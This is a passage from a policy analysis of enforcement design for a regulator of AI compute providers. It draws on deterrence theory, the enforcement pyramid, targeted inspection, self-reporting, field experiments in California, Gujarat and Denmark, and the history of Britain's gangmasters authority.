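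Two different views of companies support this approach. John Scholz treats regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. When the game is repeated, a good strategy is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, then retaliating, and forgiving it if it reforms. Braithwaite instead assumes that companies have mixed motives. Most obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and treating them as crooks destroys their goodwill, but some will exploit a regulator that only persuades. He adds that regulators must rely more on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules, which is true of AI data centres.

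Intermediate steps can also deter a breach when the threat of suspension does not. Suppose the regulator could bar the provider from taking new customers, which would cost the provider $15 million, and would do so in eight cases out of ten. With the $1 million fine, the expected sanction is $13 million, so a 77% chance of detection is enough to deter the breach.

The evidence for the pyramid is weaker than the logic. Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law and found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks but relied on quiet pressure. Braithwaite calls such agencies "benign big guns" and suggests that their powers make persuasion work. But regulators that were too timid to act could produce the same pattern, and he acknowledges that the data could not measure how effective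 the agencies were. His website lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence, but his own list of supporting studies is not a neutral survey.

The pyramid also applies only after the regulator has noticed a problem. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) ask what such theories offer a government department that struggled to adjust its inspections because it deployed its staff inflexibly. The pyramid implies that an oversight body needs a full range of sanctions and enough monitoring to know whether a company has reformed. It is less useful for dealing with unlicensed firms, which have no licence to revoke at the top of the pyramid, or with a reseller that plans to vanish after one deal and has no reason to care about future cooperation.

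### High compliance under weak penalties

Many regulators don't face the widespread defiance that Becker's condition alone would predict. *Regulatory Dealing* describes this puzzle at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied a significant portion of the time.

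In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation based on targeting. The regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group, which faces more inspections and higher fines. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm found complying in the strict group has a chance of moving back. Firms therefore have a reason to comply beyond avoiding the immediate fine, because they want to stay out of the strict group or leave it.

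Cason and Gangadharan's numbers show how this works. Compliance costs 200 per period. In the lenient group, the chance of inspection is 20% and the fine is 50, so the expected fine is 10. In the strict group, the chance is 50% and the fine is 300, so the expected fine is 150. Both are below the cost of compliance, so a firm considering only the present period would violate in either group. But a firm in the strict group that complies and passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, where it can violate cheaply again.

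With future costs discounted by 10% per period, a firm in the strict group expects to pay 1,500 in total if it never complies. It expects to pay about 877 if it complies until it returns to the lenient group and violates whenever it is there. The firm therefore complies while in the strict group, even though compliance costs more than the expected fine, largely because of the prospect of lighter treatment. If a successful inspection gives it only a 10% chance of returning to the lenient group, the second strategy costs about 1,737 and the firm does not comply.

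In the model, firms cheat while they are in good standing and comply once a bad record puts them in the strict group. With these numbers, a firm would spend only about 31% of its time in the strict group, so it would violate more than two thirds of the time. Harrington's scheme increases compliance when penalties are weak, but it does not achieve full compliance from firms with costs like these.

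Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University, who earned real money for their choices. With the numbers above, the model predicts that everyone in the strict group complies and nobody in the lenient group does. Instead, 63% complied in the strict group and 11% in the lenient one. Cason and Gangadharan attribute the smaller difference to people choosing the more profitable option often rather than always. A company may follow the model more closely than the students did because it has lawyers to help it calculate, or it may not because its managers disagree.

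Evidence from industry supports this. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied the EPA's practice of fining repeat air polluters more heavily and designating some as high-priority violators. They estimate that without this escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage constant. These estimates come from a model fitted to real plants, so they depend on its assumptions about how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment. Still, they suggest that a company's record is a valuable guide to how strictly a regulator should treat it.

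Raymond (1999), in a paper also called *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs, and may not hold otherwise. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes another explanation, that an agency tolerates violations in some contexts in return for better compliance in others. Recorded compliance may also overstate actual compliance, because a regulator that rarely inspects will record few violations.

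Harrington's model implies that an oversight body needs a record of each company's past conduct and the power to inspect some licensees more often than others without fresh suspicion. The body also needs ownership information, because otherwise a provider in the strict group could set up a sister company with a clean record and move its customers there.

### Rewarding companies that report themselves

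A regulator can also make it worthwhile for companies to report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of self-reporting: the authorities save the expense of detecting people who come forward, and those people face a known sanction rather than an uncertain one.

Suppose the chance of detection is 60% and the fine is $20 million, so a provider that stays silent about a breach expects to pay $12 million. If the regulator charges $11 million to any provider that confesses, one that discovers a breach by its own staff expects to pay less by reporting it. The offer does not encourage a provider to plan a breach that would gain it $10 million, because the reduced penalty is still larger than the gain.

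Companies lose their reason to accept the offer if the regulator stops investigating. If the chance of detection falls to 30%, staying silent costs a company only $6 million on average, and nobody would pay $11 million to confess. Outside the perimeter, where the chance may be near zero, a company has no reason to report. Self-reporting therefore works best alongside active investigation, and a regulator that replaces its inspectors with a reporting scheme may soon receive fewer reports.

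A self-reporting policy needs a clear legal basis for reducing penalties, audits to check that confessions are complete, and enough independent detection to make silence risky. It may also need to protect companies that confess from penalties by other agencies. If confessing creates a one-in-four chance of a further $20 million customs penalty that the company would otherwise have avoided, the expected cost of reporting rises to $16 million and the company stays quiet.

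### The case for reaching beyond the licence

Displacement is the strongest argument for a wide scope, because better inspection of licensees cannot prevent it and may increase it. The argument mainly supports powers to find and search unlicensed operators.

Evidence held by third parties supports a different set of powers. A provider that lies about its accelerators can alter its own register, but it would need help to alter the landlord's electricity readings or the chip supplier's sales records. Comparing the three sets of records makes a lie harder to maintain, and each extra person who has to join in might report it. The oversight body therefore needs the power to send information notices to landlords, suppliers and customers, but not authority over the rest of their business. The case for this fairly modest extension is stronger than the case for letting the body punish any wrongdoing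 it comes across.

A licensee's conduct outside its licence can also matter. A provider that misstates its capacity to lenders may be misstating it to the regulator, and the loan documents could show which figure is true. This is again a clearer argument for giving the regulator access to the evidence than for giving it power to prosecute the fraud.

### The case for staying within it

An oversight body that must cover more sites with the same staff can inspect each one less often. Suppose it can carry out 100 inspections a year and has 100 licensed sites. Each site gets one visit, and the 95% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of $19 million. If the law adds 400 unlicensed sites and the body spreads its visits evenly, the chance of detection at each site falls to about 19% and the expected penalty to $3.8 million. A breach that gains $10 million would then exceed the expected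 penalty at every site. Tips, purchase records and power data would let the body target its visits better, but a legislature that widens the scope without adding staff could still weaken deterrence.

Staff who understand accelerator logs are scarce, and they may be of little use in a money-laundering inquiry. If the body hires financial investigators instead, it may also lose the technical knowledge that justified creating it. Labour regulators such as Britain's gangmasters authority, which began by licensing labour suppliers, faced a similar choice.

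Licensees may also become less candid. An engineer might explain a suspicious power reading to a data centre inspector but call a lawyer if the same inspector could prosecute the company for smuggling. Braithwaite warns that regulation based mostly on punishment encourages whole industries to organise resistance. However, candour is less useful if it comes mainly from honest companies, and a regulator that never punishes gives dishonest companies no reason to talk.

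Overlap with the police can damage cases as well as waste money. An inspector who asks about smuggled chips may alert a suspect whom customs officers have been watching for months. Inspectors can avoid this by referring the matter to the other agency, but that agency needs the time and interest to pursue it. If it usually lacks either, giving inspectors a narrow scope means that nobody investigates the offence.

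The risk of abuse grows with the range of things an official may investigate. An oversight body could use an unrelated inquiry to pressure a provider that is contesting its orders, or a government could use one to reach the data of journalists and political opponents. The trade-offs that *Regulatory Dealing* describes carry a similar risk, since an agency that can overlook one offence in return for cooperation on another has considerable power that outsiders cannot see. Warrants, a threshold of reasonable suspicion and published reasons for each investigation reduce the risk but slow investigations somewhat.

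How much intrusion is worth accepting to prevent a given harm depends partly on values. Most of the other premises are factual and can be tested against the history of existing regulators.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Violators move outside the perimeter | Whether breaches at unlicensed sites rise after inspections of licensed ones increase, with search effort held constant |
| Third-party records expose false declarations | How often such records reveal a breach that the licensee's own files did not |
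| Companies respond to the chance of inspection | Whether randomly chosen companies behave better after an inspection or a warning of one |
| Regulators will use their severe sanctions | How often they suspend licences when the law allows it, especially those of large companies |
| Wider powers reduce candour | Whether self-reports fall after a regulator gains powers to prosecute or share information |
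| A wider remit weakens core supervision | Whether inspections per licensee and specialist staffing fall after the remit grows |

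## Field experiments on inspections and audits

Field experiments test two of these premises fairly directly. The first is that people and companies behave better after an inspection or a warning, and the second is that third-party records expose false declarations. The experiments come from workplace safety, pollution control and income tax, where regulators oversee enough sites or people for researchers to compare one group with another.

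Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit sites that have had an accident or a complaint. These sites therefore look worse than others, and they tend to improve afterwards whether or not the visit helped, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one.

### What a visit changes

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected ones in the same industries and regions. Injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected firms, relative to the uninspected ones. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. These percentages are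 converted from the published intervals, which appear to be in logarithmic units because the midpoint for injuries, −0.099, corresponds to a fall of 9.4%.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) added that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sales hardly changed on average, but the interval ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

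Levine compared the study to a clinical trial. A review by the U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence only "moderate", because the researchers never had the list from which Cal/OSHA drew firms to inspect. They had to build the comparison group from uninspected firms, some of which may have been on the list but not visited, since inspectors had some discretion. The lower rating seems fair, although the two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

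Levine and colleagues counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so an inspection can make recorded injuries go up. Levine recalls that very large manufacturing plants reported more than twice as many injuries in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor record keeping. An oversight body that judged its inspections by the number of incidents providers reported could likewise wrongly conclude that the inspections were causing harm.

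The California result supports a power to inspect without prior suspicion, since no complaint or accident prompted these visits. However, it may not reveal much about deliberate breaches. Levine suggests that firms improved because they fixed a violation, learned something from the inspector or became more aware of safety. Injuries also cost employers money, whereas a provider that secretly rents accelerators to a barred customer makes money from the breach and is unlikely to stop because of an inspector's advice.

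### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat used unannounced visits to test whether private auditors were reporting truthfully. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could not stay with one plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

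Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change this arrangement at a randomly selected half of 473 plants. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
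4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also checked some plants that were still under the old system. Auditors had reported about 84.5% of readings there as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 55.7% were. Under the new system, the figures were about 66.9% and 61.5%. Subtracting the old gap from the new one gives the effect in percentage points:

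$$(66.9 - 61.5) - (84.5 - 55.7) = -23.4$$

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. The 95% interval around the 23.4 points runs from roughly 16 to 31.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have turned on their pollution controls for the day. That could explain part of the gap under the old system even if the auditors were honest. Advance notice does not explain why, for one air pollutant, auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit when the engineers found only 19% there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more violations at the plants that did not choose or pay them.

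The plants also responded, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.41). This result depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

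The reductions came mostly from plants far above the limit, probably because the board punished those plants hardest. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off power. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the share was under 10%. Honest audits seem to have worked because the board was already willing to act on the worst results. They would probably achieve less for an oversight body that never suspends a licence or imposes a serious fine.

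The experiment cannot isolate the effect of each part of the reform. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once, so there was no randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce each other. An auditor on higher pay might keep the extra money if nobody checked the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business.

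If an oversight body orders audits, as Singapore's regulator can, it should therefore choose the auditor itself and pay it from a levy on the industry. The auditor could count the accelerators in each hall and match them to the customer register, and the body's own staff could recount those in a fifth of the racks a few days later. Data centre auditors would need time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. The pool of competent auditors would be small. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to lose, but that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

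3ie, a research funder that supported the trial, reported that the board was changing its rules to make audits independent.

### Why more inspections did little

At the same time, the same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat on the board's own inspections. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* gives the sample as 960 plants. The board more than doubled inspections in the treatment group. J-PAL explains that the experiment spread the extra visits at random across that group, so inspectors could not choose where they went. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that compliance rose only slightly.

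The main problem was that the added visits reached the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Random visits more often found minor violations, which brought mild penalties. Citations roughly doubled, but the board was no more likely to find extreme polluters or impose costly penalties.

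In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group. If this average covers all the treatment group's inspections, twice as many visits at half the cost left the total expected cost roughly unchanged. If it covers only the added visits, the total rose by about half, but mostly for plants with small violations. In terms of the deterrence condition, the board raised the chance of a visit but did little to raise the expected penalty for the worst offenders.

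Duflo and colleagues (2018) used a model fitted to the experiment to estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This simulated result depends on assumptions about how plants respond to penalties. They also found that the board had poor information about how much plants polluted. Its inspectors chose targets better than chance, but could have chosen better with more reliable data.

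Targeting can help a lot when serious violators are rare. Suppose an oversight body can make 20 visits a year to 100 sites, four of which hide serious breaches. Random visits would reach 0.8 of the four on average. If the body used power data, tips and past violations to list 20 suspicious sites, and the list included three of the four, it would reach all three. But it would never visit the fourth, and that site's owner might work this out. A few random visits each year would help the body learn what its list was missing. They would also make it harder for officials to protect a favoured company by leaving it off the list.

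Random visits worked better in California than in Gujarat, perhaps partly because the studies made different comparisons. The California comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection, so the study compared a visit with no visit. In Gujarat, nearly 80% of the plants that filed audits in the 2013 study had been inspected in the year before that trial began. An extra visit to a plant that inspectors already know may add little. Differences between safety and pollution rules could also explain the contrast, but these results give an oversight body a reason to visit every licensed site once before revisiting any.

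### Records that someone else keeps

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how often people lie in their tax returns, using an unusually large sample of more than 40,000 filers. Denmark's tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest.

The 2010 working paper of the same name, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the authority. For income that only the taxpayer reported, it was 37%. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was roughly

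$$0.95 \times 0.3\% + 0.05 \times 37\% \approx 2.1\%$$

On these figures, the 5% of income that no third party reported accounted for nearly 90% of the evasion. A National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, concludes that low evasion in rich countries is due more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

The authority chose whom to audit at random, but it did not randomly decide whose income a third party would report. People who live on self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways, though differences in honesty would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap. Auditors probably also miss more evasion where no outside record exists, so the real gap may be wider.

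The Danish result suggests that a compute provider's landlord and chip suppliers should routinely send electricity readings and chip sales records to the oversight body, before anyone suspects a breach. An information notice can obtain the same records later, but the provider may reasonably hope never to receive one. Regular reports may therefore deter more false declarations than a power to demand records case by case.

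These records are useful only if the third party has little reason to help with the lie. A landlord with a single large tenant has much more to lose by exposing that tenant than a big employer has by reporting one worker's wages. If the provider owns the landlord, the two sets of records are hardly independent. Electricity readings are also a less exact check than a wage report, because they cannot identify the customer and a hall of idle chips may draw little power.

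### Companies that nobody visited

Most of the deterrence described in the previous section depends on companies that inspectors never reach. In the second year of the Danish experiment, the tax authority tested whether the threat of an audit changes behavior by sending warning letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that the letters increased self-reported income, and that letters stating a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. People audited the year before also reported substantially more income, which suggests that they had revised their estimate of the risk.

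The subjects were individuals filing tax returns, but a similar test on compute providers would be cheap. An oversight body could warn a random half of its licensees that it would check their next capacity return, then compare the returns with outside records. It would have to carry out the checks it announced, or companies would stop believing the warnings.

Publicity may reach still more companies. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about serious violations. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the policy required a release for fines of at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, estimated the effect on other workplaces by comparing cases just above and just below this threshold, which should be very similar except that those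 above it were meant to get a press release.

Johnson found that publicising one workplace's violations led others to comply better and have fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. The study is quasi-experimental, since OSHA did not assign press releases at random. Its conclusions depend on cases with fines above and below the threshold for a press release being comparable. They might not be if inspectors or companies could push a fine to the side they preferred.

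Each press release reported what an inspection had found, so that figure does not mean that press releases can replace inspectors. The figure is also a ratio of two estimates, so an error in either would change it, and it would be very large if an extra inspection had only a small effect on other workplaces.

The evidence suggests that employers complied mainly to avoid costly reactions from their workers. This motive may be weaker in a data centre, where a breach of the rules mostly puts people other than the staff at risk. Customers and lenders might react instead, particularly if the breach involved poor security or false capacity figures. A provider whose customers want secrecy could even gain business from a report that it had kept poor records on them. Publicity about a security flaw also has to wait until the company has fixed it, or it may help an attacker. An oversight body should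 still have the power to publish its findings, but it has little basis for expecting an effect close to the one Johnson found.

### From hundreds of plants to a few providers

The largest obstacle to applying these results is that the California firms averaged 34 employees and the Gujarat plants were small or medium-sized, while most of the computing power for frontier AI comes from a few very large companies. Such a provider may run dozens of data centres and have a legal department larger than the oversight body. It can contest a penalty for years or use what it learns from an inspection at one site to prepare the others.

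The harms are also much harder to count. Injuries and pollution occur often enough to measure at several hundred sites, and even then the confidence intervals were wide. Suppose that 20 large providers each have a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year, and that regular inspections would halve this chance. If the oversight body inspected ten providers and left ten alone, researchers would need roughly 900 company-years in each group, or about 90 years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Nor would anybody want to run such an experiment if a single breach could be catastrophic.

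Smaller failures, such as wrong chip counts, missing customer records and late incident reports, are common enough to study. An oversight body could randomise which sites it recounts or which returns it checks, and learn within a year or two whether accuracy improves. However, checks at one site could also affect a company's other sites. Tentative evidence from Gujarat suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after someone had rechecked their work there. Better records would also not prove that serious breaches had become less likely, since a company hiding one has every reason to keep its other paperwork in order.

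The body should plan such tests before it introduces a new programme, because comparisons made afterwards can mislead. Levine gives the example of a voluntary safety programme whose members have far fewer injuries than their industry average. They must have below-average injury rates to join and stay in, so the comparison cannot establish whether the programme prevents any injuries. Similarly, if an oversight body supervised providers with clean records more lightly, those records would not be evidence that lighter supervision worked.

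The inspectors and auditors in these studies all worked within their existing legal remits. No experiment gave some of them wider powers, such as to search unlicensed firms, demand records from third parties or pursue offences under other laws. The studies therefore cannot settle whether wider powers reduce displacement or make companies less candid.

The closest evidence on displacement, from the 2013 Gujarat trial, is discouraging. The pollution board had no definitive list of the plants that had to file audits. About 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in the first year, although the board could legally close them for it. Some claimed the rules did not apply to them. Independent auditors made the filed reports far more accurate but did not lead significantly more plants to file.

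## How labour regulators moved from licensing to investigation

Britain's gangmasters authority opened in 2005 to license businesses that supply workers to farms and food factories. Unlike the inspectors in those field experiments, its officers gained new police-style powers in 2017, covering labour offences throughout the economy of England and Wales. The authority became part of a larger enforcement agency in April 2026.

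A gangmaster is a person or business that supplies workers to others, often for temporary, low-paid work. Like a compute provider, a gangmaster rents out a resource for clients to use, and the worst operators in either business may never apply for a licence. But exploited workers can report their treatment, even if many are afraid to. A secret rental of accelerators may have no victim on the premises, so a regulator of data centres should expect fewer complaints.

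### A licence for farm labour

In February 2004, 23 Chinese cockle-pickers died at Morecambe Bay in north-west England. In *Reviewing 20 years of labour exploitation policy*, Dixon, Pickford and colleagues (2026) recount that the Gangmasters (Licensing) Act began as a private member's bill from the MP Jim Sheridan, which the government adopted after the deaths and extended to shellfish gathering. They suspect that ministers, who generally favoured deregulation, might otherwise have let it drop. The Act created the Gangmasters Licensing Authority, which opened in 2005 and began licensing in 2006.

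A business needs a licence to supply workers to farming, horticulture, shellfish gathering and the related processing and packaging. The Fair Work Agency (2026), which now runs the scheme, lists standards on health and safety, accommodation, pay, transport, training and tax. A licensee that is not "fit and proper" can lose its licence immediately. Revocation for a failure such as paying less than the minimum wage takes effect after 20 days, and a licensee that appeals can keep trading until the hearing. A similar rule for compute providers would protect their customers from a sudden shutdown but would let a provider delay the sanction by appealing.

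GLAA (2021) describes inspections both when a business applies for a licence and while it holds one. Under current guidance (Fair Work Agency, 2026), the inspector interviews some of the workers, may visit them at home and may include the client in the inspection. The inspector can check the supplier's pay records against these interviews, much as a regulator could check a data centre operator's records against the landlord's electricity readings.

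From the start, the authority also had powers over people without a licence. Supplying workers without one could lead to ten years in prison, and using an unlicensed supplier was also a crime. Officers could enter business premises to examine records and, with a magistrate's warrant, search for unlicensed activity. In the terms used for compute providers, the law covered unlicensed firms (a) and some third parties (c).

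All of this applied only in licensed sectors. If a gangmaster sent a crew to a vegetable packing plant on Monday and a building site on Tuesday, only Monday's work needed a licence. Trade unions wanted licensing in other low-paid sectors, but, according to Dixon and colleagues, the government replied that the evidence supported it only in farming and shellfish. This test is hard for a regulator to meet, because an authority that inspects farms will mostly collect evidence about farms.

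### Police-style powers across the economy

By 2015, ministers believed that exploitation was spreading in ways the existing bodies could not handle. The UK government's *Immigration Act 2016 Factsheet* blamed organised criminal gangs and said that no existing penalty was designed for repeat offenders. The Immigration Act 2016 renamed the authority the Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority (GLAA) and allowed it to investigate labour offences in any sector. Licensing still covered only the same sectors as before, so a gangmaster in construction didn't need a licence, but the authority could now investigate one for forced labour.

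The new remit covered offences under four laws:

| Law | Main offences |
|---|---|
| Gangmasters (Licensing) Act 2004 | Supplying workers without a licence, using an unlicensed supplier, holding false licence documents, obstructing officers |
| Employment Agencies Act 1973 | Charging people a fee for finding them work, running an agency despite a ban |
| National Minimum Wage Act 1998 | Deliberately underpaying workers, keeping false pay records or none |
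| Modern Slavery Act 2015, Parts 1 and 2 | Slavery, servitude, forced labour and trafficking, and breaching court orders meant to prevent them |

From April 2017, specially authorised officers could stop and search people, obtain search warrants under police law, arrest suspects without a warrant and seize documents and computer data. They could use reasonable force. These powers applied only in England and Wales. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, the authority could investigate licensing offences but had no police-style powers.

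The Act also added a milder sanction to the enforcement pyramid, which could also be used against unlicensed businesses. Mondaq's *The Employment Rights Act 2025* describes the current version. A business suspected of a labour offence can sign an undertaking, lasting up to two years, to put things right, for example by improving its records. If it refuses to sign or breaks the undertaking, a court can impose an order, and breaching the order can lead to prison or a fine. An oversight body could use undertakings in the same way with an accelerator cloud that had failed to apply for a licence.

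### Whether to expand one sector at a time

The campaign group Focus on Labour Exploitation (FLEX) had long wanted the authority to have a wider remit, but objected to how the government introduced it. In *UK Immigration Act 2016* (2016), FLEX argued that the authority should expand into one sector at a time, so that it had the time and money to learn about each. The government then planned to make the change within months and had not yet set the authority's budget for the year. FLEX feared that the authority would lose its existing expertise while trying to cover the whole labour market on a "shoestring" budget.

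The government's main counterargument was that officers should follow intelligence to wherever the risk was greatest. This is persuasive for criminal investigations, because a gang can move its workers from farms to car washes faster than Parliament can extend licensing. It is less persuasive for routine inspection, where officers need to know what normal records look like in a particular industry. A compute regulator could combine the two approaches. From its first day, it could have the power to investigate any provider, but begin regular inspections with the large accelerator clouds and add resellers once it understood their business.

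The police-style powers arrived almost seven months later than FLEX had expected, and with more money. The extra time and money met part of the objection, although the government still extended the powers to every sector at once.

FLEX also worried that witnesses would stay silent. The same Act made it an offence to work illegally, and FLEX expected migrants to avoid any official who might report them. In its factsheet, the government promised that the labour enforcement bodies would leave immigration offences to others but would "work closely" with immigration officers, which might not reassure a frightened worker. People who know about a breach at a data centre could have similar fears. For example, a reseller that wants to report a smuggler may have made a customs error of its own. Information sharing needs limits that witnesses can understand, or the regulator may lose some of its best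 sources.

### What the police inspectorate found

Because the new powers resembled those of the police, the Home Office made them conditional on visits from HMICFRS, the inspectorate that oversees police forces. HMICFRS's *Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority* (2023) gives the results, although the inspectors did their fieldwork between June and October 2018 and HMICFRS's *Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority inspections* dates the report to April 2019. The latter lists no later inspection, so the findings cover only the first year and a half of the new powers.

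The authority grew from 72 staff to 130. The government gave it an extra £2.5 million in 2017–18 and £2 million in 2018–19, when its net budget was £6.5 million. By July 2018 it had 36 officers with police-style powers, more than the 24 the government had expected. Most were former police officers.

Between May 2017 and July 2018 the authority carried out 139 searches under warrant, and its officers made 44 arrests. Joint operations led by the police and other agencies produced another 69 arrests. In September 2018 the authority had 135 criminal investigations open, but its work had led to only six convictions and five undertakings. HMICFRS considered these numbers low at face value but thought it too early to judge, because complex cases take a long time to reach trial, and it expected more to do so in the following months.

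Referrals of potential victims of modern slavery to the government's support system allow a rough comparison with the period before the reform. The authority made 38 referrals in 2014–15 and 55 in the 15 months to July 2018, or about 44 a year. Annual referrals had risen by about 16%, while staff numbers had risen by 81%. Referrals are a weak measure of performance because they depend on how many victims officers meet and what those people want, but they give little sign of a large improvement.

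Practical problems accounted for much of what held the authority back. Prosecutors took nine months to give advice in one case. Officers worked from home and sometimes kept seized evidence there overnight. The unit that prepared case files for court spent much of its time correcting errors in the computer system and booking hire cars. The authority could not adequately investigate finances, although the motive for labour exploitation is usually financial. An oversight body with the power to seize servers would need secure storage and people who could examine them, and it could not count on help from friendly former colleagues in the police.

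The law also hindered investigators, because Parliament had drafted it to stop officers from using licensing powers and police-style powers at the same time. An officer who found signs of forced labour during a routine licence inspection could not switch to the police-style powers on the spot. To get employment records for a wider labour offence, investigators had to apply to the Crown Court, whereas a magistrate could authorise a search for the same kind of records in a licensing case. Officers complained that some of the resulting delays could lead to evidence being lost.

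The separation stops officials from using routine inspections to get around the protections of criminal suspects. But the rule should also say what an inspector does on finding evidence of a crime. For example, an inspector checking the backup power at a data centre might notice crates of accelerators with false customs labels. The inspector needs a way to keep the crates there until someone with the right authority arrives, because otherwise the smuggler could move them.

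HMICFRS found some reassurance that the authority's officers were not abusing their powers. The body that investigates complaints against the police had received none about the authority's officers. The authority recorded 93 successful applications for search warrants and only two refusals, though it was not certain it had recorded every refusal. But it could not tell the inspectors how often its officers had used force against people, so nobody could check whether they used it sparingly.

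Licensed suppliers and their clients also regularly passed intelligence to the authority after it gained these powers. This is modest evidence that companies will still talk to a regulator that can arrest people. However, some may have been reporting competitors, which requires less trust than admitting their own mistakes, and there is no comparable count from before 2017.

### What happened to licensing

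The reform created 58 posts, more than the 36 officers with police-style powers, so the authority may not have had to move staff from licensing to investigations. The number of licensees also stayed fairly steady, at around 1,100 in GLAA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018-19* and around 1,000 in the following year's report.

Neither number measures how closely the authority supervised these businesses. The most useful figures for that would be inspections per licensee and revocations each year, before and after 2017. HMICFRS did not compare these because it had examined only the new powers, but it warned the authority not to neglect licensing as it built up its criminal work. Dixon and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the authority had stopped publishing performance information. That makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether investigations had displaced inspections.

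HMICFRS learned of a few cases in which criminal investigators and licensing staff were acting against the same people without proper coordination. In one, the authority rushed to revoke a gangmaster's licence because his trial for labour abuse was about to begin. He had held a valid licence throughout the authority's own criminal investigation. A compute regulator should give both teams a shared case file and require them to review a company's licence whenever a criminal investigation begins.

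### Separating the powers from the money

The authority gained powers, money and staff at almost the same time, and its chief executive died eight months after the powers came into force. No similar authority went without the reform, so there is no good way to estimate how much each change contributed, though a few details help.

Powers alone seem to have achieved very little. From December 2016 to April 2017, the authority had temporary powers to investigate minimum wage and employment agency offences. HMICFRS understood that it never used them. Four months is a short time and the main recruitment drive had not yet begun, but the lack of use is consistent with officers needing time and training before they can use a new power effectively.

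The new powers let the authority make arrests itself outside the licensed sectors, where it would previously have had to rely on the police. The 69 arrests in joint operations suggest that relying on the police could work when they were willing. The main benefit of the new powers was probably that the authority could pursue cases the police considered unimportant. A compute regulator could benefit in the same way if export-control officers and the police were too busy to investigate an unlicensed data centre.

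Money and staff are a more likely explanation for the number of cases, since thirty-six officers can carry out more searches than a dozen with the same powers. In their response to the *UK Labour Market Enforcement Strategy 2019 to 2020*, the Home Office and business ministers credited the authority with more than 220 investigations over the previous year. That figure covers a full year, whereas the earlier figure of 135 counts investigations open on one date, so the two do not establish that activity increased.

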